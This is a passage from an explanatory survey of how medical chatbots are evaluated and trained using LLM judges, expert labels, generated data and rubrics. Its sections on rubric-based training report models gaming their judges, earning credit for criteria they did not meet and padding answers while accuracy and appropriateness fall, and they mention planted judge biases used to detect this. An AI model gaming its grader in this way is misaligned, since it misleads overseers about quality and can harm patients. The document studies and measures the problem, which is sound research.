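The judge passes 91% of this sample and the nurse 80%, a gap of −11 points, so the corrected rate is 92% − 11% = 81%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the gap / 200 + variance of the judge's marks / 10,000)

The gap is 1 in size for the 30 answers on which they disagree and 0 for the others, so its variance is 0.138. The variance of the judge's marks is 0.074, and the margin is about 5.2 points.

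The nurse's 200 marks alone would give 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points. She would need about 230 marks to match the precision of the corrected estimate, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added as much precision as about 30 more marks, or 15% more. More verdicts would hardly help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the gap between the judge and the nurse. Without the correction, the hospital would report 92% with a margin of only half a point, even though that figure is 11 points too high.

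A weaker judge should also count for less. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that averages the corrected estimate with the expert's own, using the weight that gives the smallest margin. Here the corrected estimate gets a weight of 0.62, the result is 80.6%, and the 200 labels do the work of about 250. They proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same data, and that the gain can't exceed a factor of

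1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the expert's. In the example ρ² is 0.21, so the ceiling is 1.26.

The number of expert reviews a developer should plan for also depends on ρ². Kim (2026) showed in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that a study needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) expert reviews to match the precision of n* expert reviews alone, however many judge ratings it adds. With a strong judge (ρ² = 0.7), 65 expert reviews and 2,000 judge ratings can match 200 expert reviews, and the minimum is 60. With the judge in the example, the minimum is 159. The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the study will have too few expert reviews.

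These guarantees hold only if the sample is drawn at random from the material the judge is marking and the judge hasn't learned from that sample. If the hospital adjusts the judge's instructions until they fit the nurse's 200 marks, the gap between judge and nurse will look smaller than it is. The method also assumes the nurse is right. The two experts in Gatto and colleagues' study agreed on only 85% of pairs, so the 81% is the share this nurse would accept, and a colleague might accept more or less.

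Tracking drift takes even more labels. If the hospital repeats the exercise with a new sample every month, the difference between two months has a margin of about 7 points, so a fall from 81% to 76% could easily be missed. The nurse working alone would have to mark about 6,100 answers to get a margin of one point on a single month's figure. Re-scoring a fixed set of labelled items avoids much of this noise, but it detects changes only in the judge, not in the chatbot or in medical opinion.

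### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it marks. Let b be the share of the model's answers that really deserve a pass, and a the share of answers that the judge marks correctly. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them faulty, and a judge assesses at most 90 of them correctly. The judge then makes at least 10 mistakes, each either a missed fault or a false alarm. If it misses 4 faults, it catches 6 and raises at least 6 false alarms. However many faults it misses, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches faults, so at most half of its rejections are correct. Even if it catches all 10 faults and wrongly rejects only 10 sound answers, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's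 verdicts give the same precision as 180 expert labels alone.

The theorem assumes pass-or-fail marks, an unbiased estimate and experts who label a random sample. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit on prediction-powered inference for judges that give probabilities. The limit loosens as the judge gets better. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it marks, the possible gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A hospital that uses a leading model to mark a small, cheap chatbot may therefore save a good deal of expert labelling, but the developer of the leading model has no better judge available.

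The limit also may not hold where marking is much easier than answering. For example, checking whether a reply mentions an ambulance is easier than writing the reply. But checking whether a message belongs at Level 1 takes much the same knowledge as assigning the level, so the limit probably matters for urgency labels.

Even where the limit doesn't apply, the saving may be small. In the worked example, the judge marks 85% of the sample correctly and 80% of the chatbot's answers deserve a pass, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet even the best weighting saves only a fifth of the labels. Dorner and colleagues computed the largest possible gains on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies, and nearly all were below a factor of two. The exceptions occurred when the leading models of the time marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are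 now old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so progress that improves both doesn't remove the limit.

High agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Dorner and colleagues proved that at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%, a judge can be free of overall bias and still save no labels. If the hospital uses the judge's marks without correction, it may even rank its candidates in the wrong order. Suppose several chatbots sort messages into urgent and not urgent, and each correctly sorts every message the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as errors, so the best chatbot ranks last.

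### Judges with measured error rates

Another approach is to measure how often the judge passes sound answers and how often it passes faulty ones, and then work backwards from its overall pass rate. In the worked example it passes 156 of 160 sound answers (97.5%) and 26 of 40 faulty ones (65%). If it passes 92% of the large set, the true pass rate should be

(0.92 − 0.65) / (0.975 − 0.65) = 83%

The margin is about 10 points, almost twice as wide as it would be if the hospital had ignored the judge. The denominator is the gap between the judge's pass rates for sound and for faulty answers. If the judge passes most faulty answers, this gap is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimate.

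Choi and colleagues tested this approach on 56 pairs from eight models that judged one another's answers. Only 6 pairs would have saved any human labels on MMLU-Pro, and none would have on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. These results are stronger evidence against the method than against the judges. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reverts to the average of the expert's labels when the judge is poor, so in theory it never does worse than the expert alone, although the weight is uncertain when there are few labels.

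Measured error rates are more useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the failure rate the judge would report, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the hospital will accept failures in up to 25% of answers. The judge rejects 35% of faulty answers and 2.5% of sound ones, so at that limit it would reject 10.6% of all answers. Allowing for chance variation in 10,000 verdicts lowers the threshold to 10.1%. The judge actually rejected 8%, so the chatbot would pass if the error rates were exact. But they were estimated from only 200 labels, which lowers the threshold to 7.1%, and the chatbot fails. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". Their test keeps the risk of approving an unsafe system below a chosen level, but prediction-powered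 methods were generally better at approving safe ones. The advantage of their test is that it shows the hospital what is wrong with its judge, which in this case passes far too many faulty answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the expert labels. This restriction makes the estimates vary less, but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when items were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest where labels were fewest, so the method suits a hospital with one nurse, provided the hospital wants a good estimate more than a strict guarantee.

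### Biases that more verdicts cannot reveal

When a judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one, its verdicts alone may not show whether it is biased. If it prefers a long reply to a short one 73% of the time, the standard preference formula gives the long reply a one-point lead. The long reply may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add a point for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that no number of comparisons can distinguish them if each reply has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. In their data, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split between quality and bias.

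Software that tries to remove length bias from such data therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues found that the correction did harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The correlation could well be that high in medicine, since a reply that explains why jaw pain matters is both longer and better than one that doesn't.

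One remedy is for experts to label a few items and for the developer to apply the correction only if it brings the judge closer to those labels. With ten or more labelled items, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 simulated decisions. Another remedy is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any difference in its preference must come from presentation. This needs no expert labels, but someone has to make sure that the longer version adds nothing new. The problem was worst with cheap judges. For five that were competent but biased, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers (out of 30) that the ranking recovered. It made no difference for the leading models.

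Some guarantees don't involve experts. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far a judge's scores move when they change something irrelevant, such as formatting. They then add enough random noise to keep the effect within a set tolerance. The guarantee covers only the batch and the types of change they tested. It also doesn't establish that the judge is right, so a judge that consistently and wrongly attributes jaw pain to a dental problem could qualify.

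### Choosing which items the expert sees

A judge may be uncertain about an item because it lacks information about what experts would say, or because it correctly predicts that they would disagree. Another label helps only in the first case, so if the nurse has time for only a few items, it seems sensible to give her items of that kind. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated the two kinds of uncertainty with a statistical model that learns how many human labels the judge's prediction is worth. He tested it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. For the same number of new labels, choosing items by the first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well, so the data don't yet justify the more elaborate method.

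Lail also found that a judge's stated confidence can be worthless for this purpose. He asked a model to predict the rolls of loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was informative enough to make its predictions almost perfect. In Choi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models were usually more accurate when they were more confident, though most were overconfident. Using confidence only to form the groups for a stratified sample is safer, because the estimate then stays valid even if confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

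Kim suggests having experts review more of the items on which the judge predicts their assessments poorly. This saves up to 12.9% of the reviews if the judge predicts experts well on one kind of item (ρ² = 0.8) and hardly at all on another (0.1), but barely 2% if the two values are closer (0.6 and 0.3).

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of which items people should label to measure how well a judge agrees with them. The method draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole dataset. People then label only that subset. Compared with a single random subset, this cut the estimation error by 18.7% on average and the labels needed by 32.5%, and in a medical example it saved about $1,040. However, the estimate is no longer unbiased. The method depends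 on disagreements between models resembling those between models and people, which is doubtful where all the models share a gap in their knowledge.

If the nurse just wants to find and fix faults, she should look where they are likely. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 answers as suspicious, and 40% of those are faulty, compared with 2% of the other 9,500. The true fault rate across all the answers is then 3.9%. The nurse has time for 400 reviews.

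| How she spends 400 reviews | Faults she can expect to find | What she learns about the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| All on flagged answers | 160 | Almost nothing |
| All on random answers | 16 | 3.9%, give or take 1.9 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 random from the rest | 84 | 3.9%, give or take 1.9 points |

The first plan finds ten times as many faults as the second. But the 40% she sees applies only to flagged answers, and her reviews don't show how many faults the program missed. Even if she checked all 500 flagged answers and found the 200 faults, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2%, if every other answer were sound, to 97%, if none were. Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring this *verification bias*. It can also hide drift, because a hospital that reviews only flagged answers will see no change if the program misses a new kind of fault.

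The mixed plan finds more than five times as many faults as random review and estimates the overall rate just as precisely, because she can weight each group by its known size. This requires every answer to have a known, nonzero chance of review. The hospital also cannot let that chance dwindle toward zero as it comes to trust the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which ranks models by combining a judge's predictions with human preferences, includes a theorem on the need for persistent human sampling. A better judge allows a lower rate of human labelling, but the rate could fall to zero only if the judge were perfect.

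## Training experiments that replace human examples with generated ones

The equations for repeated training explain why a model needs some information from outside itself, but can't predict how much a real language model needs. Researchers can measure that by training copies of one model on different mixtures of human and generated examples and comparing the results.

### Replacing human examples step by step

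In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced increasing shares of the human examples in a training set with generated ones, keeping the set's size fixed. They used eight datasets, four for fact verification (deciding whether a text supports a claim) and four for answering questions about a text. To generate examples, they gave GPT-3.5 a few human ones and had it write new claims or questions, with answers, about other source texts. They then trained Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on human-written items.

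Replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only slightly on every dataset, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. Further tests examined that last 10%, mostly with training sets of 5,000 examples. Making just 125 of those examples human gave better results than using generated data alone, on every dataset and in all three runs. The pattern also held when GPT-4 wrote the examples and when the researchers trained a different model.

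Ashok and May then estimated how much generated data would match a small addition of human data. On WANLI, a fact-verification dataset, 200 human examples helped as much as more than 17,000 generated ones, so a human example was better value if it cost less than about 85 times as much as a generated one. On a set of questions about fairy tales, the estimate was 200,000 generated examples. They read that figure as a sign that generated data alone may never reach the same level, not as a literal amount.

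Part of the gain may come from the model learning the annotators' habits. Generated questions were longer and copied more words from the source text, while people rephrased more and mostly asked about its beginning. The test items came from the same annotation process as the human training examples, so a model that picked up these habits would have scored better. Similarly, a chatbot trained on 125 of the nurse's labels might learn where she draws the line between Level 2 and Level 3 without learning any medicine.

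The human examples weren't all written by experts. In WANLI, a model drafted the examples and people reviewed them. 200 of these reviewed examples were as useful for training as 17,000 unreviewed ones, which suggests that reviewing drafts can provide much of the benefit of writing examples by hand. However, this result comes from one dataset, and its test items had been through the same review.

The closest test with newer models, though not a replication, is *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compared preference labels at equal cost instead of in equal numbers. A human label cost an estimated $1.30 and a generated one a cent or two, so for general helpfulness $100 bought 76 human examples or nearly 10,000 generated ones. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, generated data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and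 adding more then brought little further gain or did harm. Human data became competitive only at a budget of $13,000, where it overtook the best generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models and on summarising for none.

Mixing the two sources didn't beat the better one alone, which seems to contradict Ashok and May. But at least 95% of the $13,000 spent on these mixtures went to human labels, so at least an eighth of the examples were human. Nobody tried adding 125 human labels to a large generated set. Training on a small amount of human data alone could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summary 41% of the time before training and 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 to recover the loss. Labels inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training. None of this human data came from specialists, and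 a model scored the results.

Other experiments show no steep loss. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports differences of at most 2% between human and generated training data for text classification with Gemma and Qwen models. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a small model learned more from a larger model's answers than from the dataset's original answers to the same questions, probably because the new answers were better formatted and included reasoning. The value of adding a few human examples therefore seems to depend on whether they contain information the generator lacks, such as a hospital's own rules for urgency.

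### Retraining medical models on their own output

Each of these experiments trained a model on generated data only once. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeated the cycle with medical records. They trained a model on real records and had it write a synthetic set. The next model trained only on that set and wrote another, and so on for four rounds. Each model started from the original pretrained weights, so any decline had to come from the data rather than from accumulated training.

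The researchers ran this loop on several kinds of material:

- **Radiology reports.** GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. Its vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia survived.
- **General clinical notes.** On 790 notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222. Perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787, although the models became more and more confident about their own text.
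- **Glaucoma records.** Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, used *more* distinct words each round, rising from 11,195 to 37,456. The additions were mostly irrelevant, and terms for the subtypes of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. A developer who tracked vocabulary size would have seen an improvement.
- **X-ray images.** An image generator trained on 5,534 chest X-rays drifted towards middle-aged men. The male share rose from 53% to about 70%, and signs of pneumonia became rarer.

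The most worrying result came from a model that wrote reports on X-rays. It trained on the same 9,781 real images in every round, but the reports paired with them were synthetic. At first 96% of the model's reports were unique, but by the fourth round fewer than 1% were. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the image showed a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average detection of five critical findings fell from about 80% to 8%, and a composite safety score fell from 0.843 to 0.381. The model learned from the synthetic reports to ignore the images, so using real images didn't protect it.

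Some of these measurements are rough because they come from programs that searched the reports for key words. Two counts for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) contradict each other. One shows detection falling from 82% to 30%, while the other shows the condition in 95% of the final reports, perhaps because it included phrases like "no pneumothorax". The loss of variety is too large for such errors to explain.

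The design is extreme. Every round replaced all the real records, whereas a hospital's archive keeps its old records and gains new human-written ones. No clinician corrected the reports before the next model learned from them. Most of the text experiments used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models. The sampling settings also contributed to the loss, because they limited GPT-2 to the 50 most probable next words and further favoured the likeliest of those. Rare findings therefore became rarer each time a model wrote reports, even if the next model learned its training data perfectly. The experiment shows how a closed loop fails, but not how fast a hospital's records would deteriorate.

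### What the physicians' corrections did

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries, four versions for each of 25 patients, until they considered them acceptable. They didn't know which training round each summary came from. They changed 57% of the text when the model had trained on real summaries, 65% after one round of synthetic training, and about 88% in the last two rounds, when they kept less than 22% of the model's text. The 57% figure shows that the summaries were already poor before synthetic training, so they had little room to get worse.

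He and colleagues used the edits only to measure quality. They didn't train any later model on the corrected summaries, so the study doesn't show whether physicians' corrections would have stopped the decline. They still call for mandatory sign-off by clinicians, and argue that casual reviewers who are short of time would miss unsafe text. Both claims are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. The two physicians in the study did notice the decline, and rewrote nearly everything.

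The study tested three automatic remedies on GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports. The first mixed fresh real reports into each round, and the second generated more synthetic reports in each round. The third combined 25% real data with a filter that kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured unusual real reports. The table gives the results after four rounds. The original model had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real reports and a vocabulary of several thousand words.

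| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in the model's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real, unfiltered | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | 93 |

Adding 25% real data nearly restored the model's ability to predict real reports, and raising the share to 75% lowered perplexity only slightly more, to 6.2. Ashok and May's experiment also found that the first portion of real data brought most of the improvement. But the vocabulary of the model's own writing hardly recovered. With 25% real data and no filter, it used even fewer words than with no real data, and the 93 words it used with the filter are still a tiny fraction of the original vocabulary. A hospital that checked only how well its model predicted real records would miss this. He and colleagues also conclude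 that more synthetic data worsened the results, but the perplexity of 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209, so the comparison shows only that adding more didn't help.

### Who writes the rubric

In rubric-based training, a judge scores several of the model's answers to each prompt, as in the jaw-pain example. The usual training method then compares those answers with one another:

advantage = (answer's reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

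Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four replies score 0.74, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.26, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so a criterion that every reply meets has no effect on training.

In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench comparison, training with physicians' rubrics and training with rubrics generated from reference answers gave nearly equal scores of about 35%. Training a model to imitate expert answers gave 20.4%. Training on a judge's scores from 1 to 10 gave 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer. Expert answers therefore helped much more as a standard for grading than as text to imitate. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", also did worse than criteria written for each question. Pitfalls,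 the criteria for errors to avoid, made no difference when a model wrote them. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that anticipating the errors that matter takes human experience.

Later studies compared the rubrics themselves and found a wider gap between experts and models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks attractive, and had experts write criteria for each pair. Rubrics from leading models performed much worse than the human ones. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, matched each generated criterion to the closest one that physicians had written for the same question, then matched each physician's criterion to the closest generated one to find what the model had missed. Without examples, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the physicians poorly. It did better after seeing the rubrics that physicians had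 written for 20 similar questions. A hospital could imitate this by having its nurses write rubrics for a varied sample of messages. *OpenRubrics* (2025) instead checks generated rubrics against existing preference labels, and keeps a rubric only if it leads to the same choice between two answers as the label.

These results can be consistent with the near-tie on HealthBench, because a rubric that misses half of what a physician would ask for may still improve a weak model while failing on pairs chosen to be hard. The HealthBench comparison also has a problem, because GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the final test. A model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have kept that advantage in the test.

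### Gaining points while answers get worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then re-graded the answers using the same rubrics. Whenever the training judge credited the model with meeting a criterion it hadn't met before, the researchers checked whether all three panel members disagreed.

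With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly awarded credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In a typical error, the judge gave full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Under a criterion like "assigns Level 1 and tells the patient to call an ambulance", a reply could earn the points without mentioning the ambulance. With the stronger judge, the share of false new credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

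Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel compared the resulting model's answers with those of the untrained model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and far less concise (down 2.91).

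Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contain. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Having physicians write the rubric reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, since 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics rewards inclusion.

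*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how scores are calculated. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the share of points earned under the detailed criteria for each case, much like the training reward. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that weren't used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

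Before any training, the researchers could see the incentive when they edited the untrained model's answers and re-scored them. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Because the reward is a weighted sum, points that are easy to earn can make up for a missing decision.

Their remedy groups the criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. In the jaw-pain rubric, the nurse could combine "assigns Level 1" and "tells her to call an ambulance" into one item worth 2.0. An answer that didn't tell her to call an ambulance would then score 1.9/3.9, or 0.49, instead of 0.74. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

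| Training on the medical rubrics | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way scores are combined does matter. Giving one overall mark, which was also the best version in Gunjal and colleagues' tests, worked as well as the full method. But more than 60% of the loss remained. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total, and grouping can't penalise an error that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for much of the remaining loss.

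Training the same model to imitate the sample answers that came with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3 and improved coverage, but lowered its score on a medical exam by nearly 6 points. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite, with imitation doing worst. The two studies used different models and different answers, so it remains unclear whether a developer with good answers should use them for imitation or for grading.

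In both studies of gaming, models judged the final answers. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as such graders agree with one another, but this agreement was on single criteria, not on which answer is better overall. The evidence of gaming is still fairly strong, because judge models from several companies preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Other researchers are building more controlled tests. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias in the judge so that they can tell when the model starts to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training and tracks how far the training judge's scores rise above those of a stronger judge.

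### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the model improves, since more and more of its criteria are met by every answer. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, therefore trained a rubric writer alongside the model that answers. At each training step, one copy of the model writes several answers, another writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. The rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that

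- separate the answers from one another
- cover different aspects of quality
- resemble the rubric that physicians wrote for the question
- help the model revise its answer so that it scores better on the physicians' rubric

The last two tie the rubric writer to expert judgement. In a second version, the researchers removed this link and rewarded revisions that scored better on the writer's own rubric. They tested both versions on difficult HealthBench cases, which have physician-written rubrics, and on RaR-Medicine, a medical dataset with model-generated rubrics. The figures are the percentages of available points that the 4-billion-parameter model earned.

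| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 |
| After imitating another model's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 |
| Then fixed physician rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| Then changing rubrics with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| Then changing rubrics without the anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 |

Changing the rubrics improved results on HealthBench whether or not physicians' rubrics guided the changes. On RaR-Medicine, only the version anchored to physicians' rubrics did better than the original model. Without that anchor, the model apparently learned what earns points on HealthBench-style questions and little that carried over. Fixed physician rubrics had the same weakness, and they also lowered the model's score in general conversation from 7.5 to 6.0 out of 10. Having experts write a rubric evidently doesn't by itself stop a model from overfitting to it. With an 8-billion-parameter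 model, the anchored version's lead over fixed physician rubrics shrank to about 4 points on both HealthBench and RaR-Medicine.

It is much less clear whether the changing rubrics agree with experts. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, used the same judge for training and testing, and had no clinicians read the answers. When they used the trained rubric writer to choose between answers in RubricBench, it matched the human preference about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Rubrics that are good for training can evidently be poor at picking the answer people prefer.

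The anchor also consists of rubrics that physicians wrote before training began, so it can go out of date just as stored labels can.

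## Comparisons of model judges with expert judges

In most of the rubric experiments, models graded the final answers, so the results depend on whether a model judge marks as an expert would. Researchers usually check this by having experts and the model mark the same answers. Careful comparisons hide which system wrote each answer, randomize the order of the answers, and give the experts and the model the same instructions.

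Comparing a model judge with experts can show how often they agree, whether the judge is too lenient or too strict, and whether it ranks systems in the same order as the experts do. But the comparison treats the experts' marks as correct, so when the experts are wrong and the judge is right, the judge's mark is counted as an error. The comparison also tests the judge only on existing answers, and a model trained against the judge may learn to exploit mistakes that were rare in that sample.

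### Agreement in health studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviews 134 studies. Thirteen of them reported raw agreement between a model judge and experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. A judge that checked individual claims in hospital summaries agreed with experts 89% of the time, compared with 73% for one that assessed mental-health counselling. Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with values from 0.59 to 0.88. The study with the lowest kappa had 80% raw agreement.

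A second review, Li, Akhtar and colleagues' *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), covered 49 studies and found a similar pattern. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, although these ranges seem to mix different statistics. The evidence behind such figures is often limited. Thirteen of the 49 studies had no human evaluators, and the median number in the others was three.

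The choice of reference standard can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In an invented example of how this can happen, three nurses sort 100 messages into urgent and not urgent. They are unanimous on 60 and split two to one on the other 40. The judge matches them on 45 of the unanimous messages and guesses at random on the split ones. Any answer to a split message matches at least one nurse, so the judge's score on that standard rises as the nurses disagree more. Here it agrees with at least one nurse on 85% of messages but with the majority on only about 65%.

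### Specialists' ratings of answers to real questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, whereas most medical tests use invented questions. The study compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each of 149 physicians compared two answers side by side to questions from their own specialty and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

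The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs per criterion, or 30 pairs across the five criteria. The last column below converts each average tau into a count of pairs.

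| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Random guessing would get about 15 pairs right. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. Their judgments also showed larger differences between systems than the specialists' did.

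Some of the disagreement may be noise. The specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, so a judge that reversed them made no serious mistake. But they clearly placed GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, while GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favourably. Answer length may also have influenced the specialists. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

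Pooling several judges can cancel their individual errors, but not the errors they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of how wordy other models were had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If all the judges in a pool equate wordiness with length, combining their ratings will not correct for it.

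OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. These facts give more reason to doubt OpenEvidence's win than the comparison of judges with specialists, since the judges and specialists graded the same answers. The researchers did not tune the judges, so a developer who adapted a judge to these questions might get closer agreement.

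### Leniency when information is missing

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether judges notice unjustified confidence. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A safe reply would point out that something was missing, qualify its advice or ask a question. For instance, if the woman with the pillow had sent only the first half of her message, the chatbot should have asked about other symptoms before blaming her teeth.

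Four models each answered all 50 prompts, and the same four judged the 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and the author, also a physician, marked a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them or what the model judges had decided. The table shows how many of those 50 each rater considered appropriate.

| Rater | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
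| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

How lenient the model judges look depends a good deal on which clinician they are compared with. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. GPT-5.5 approved 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the stricter clinician approved.

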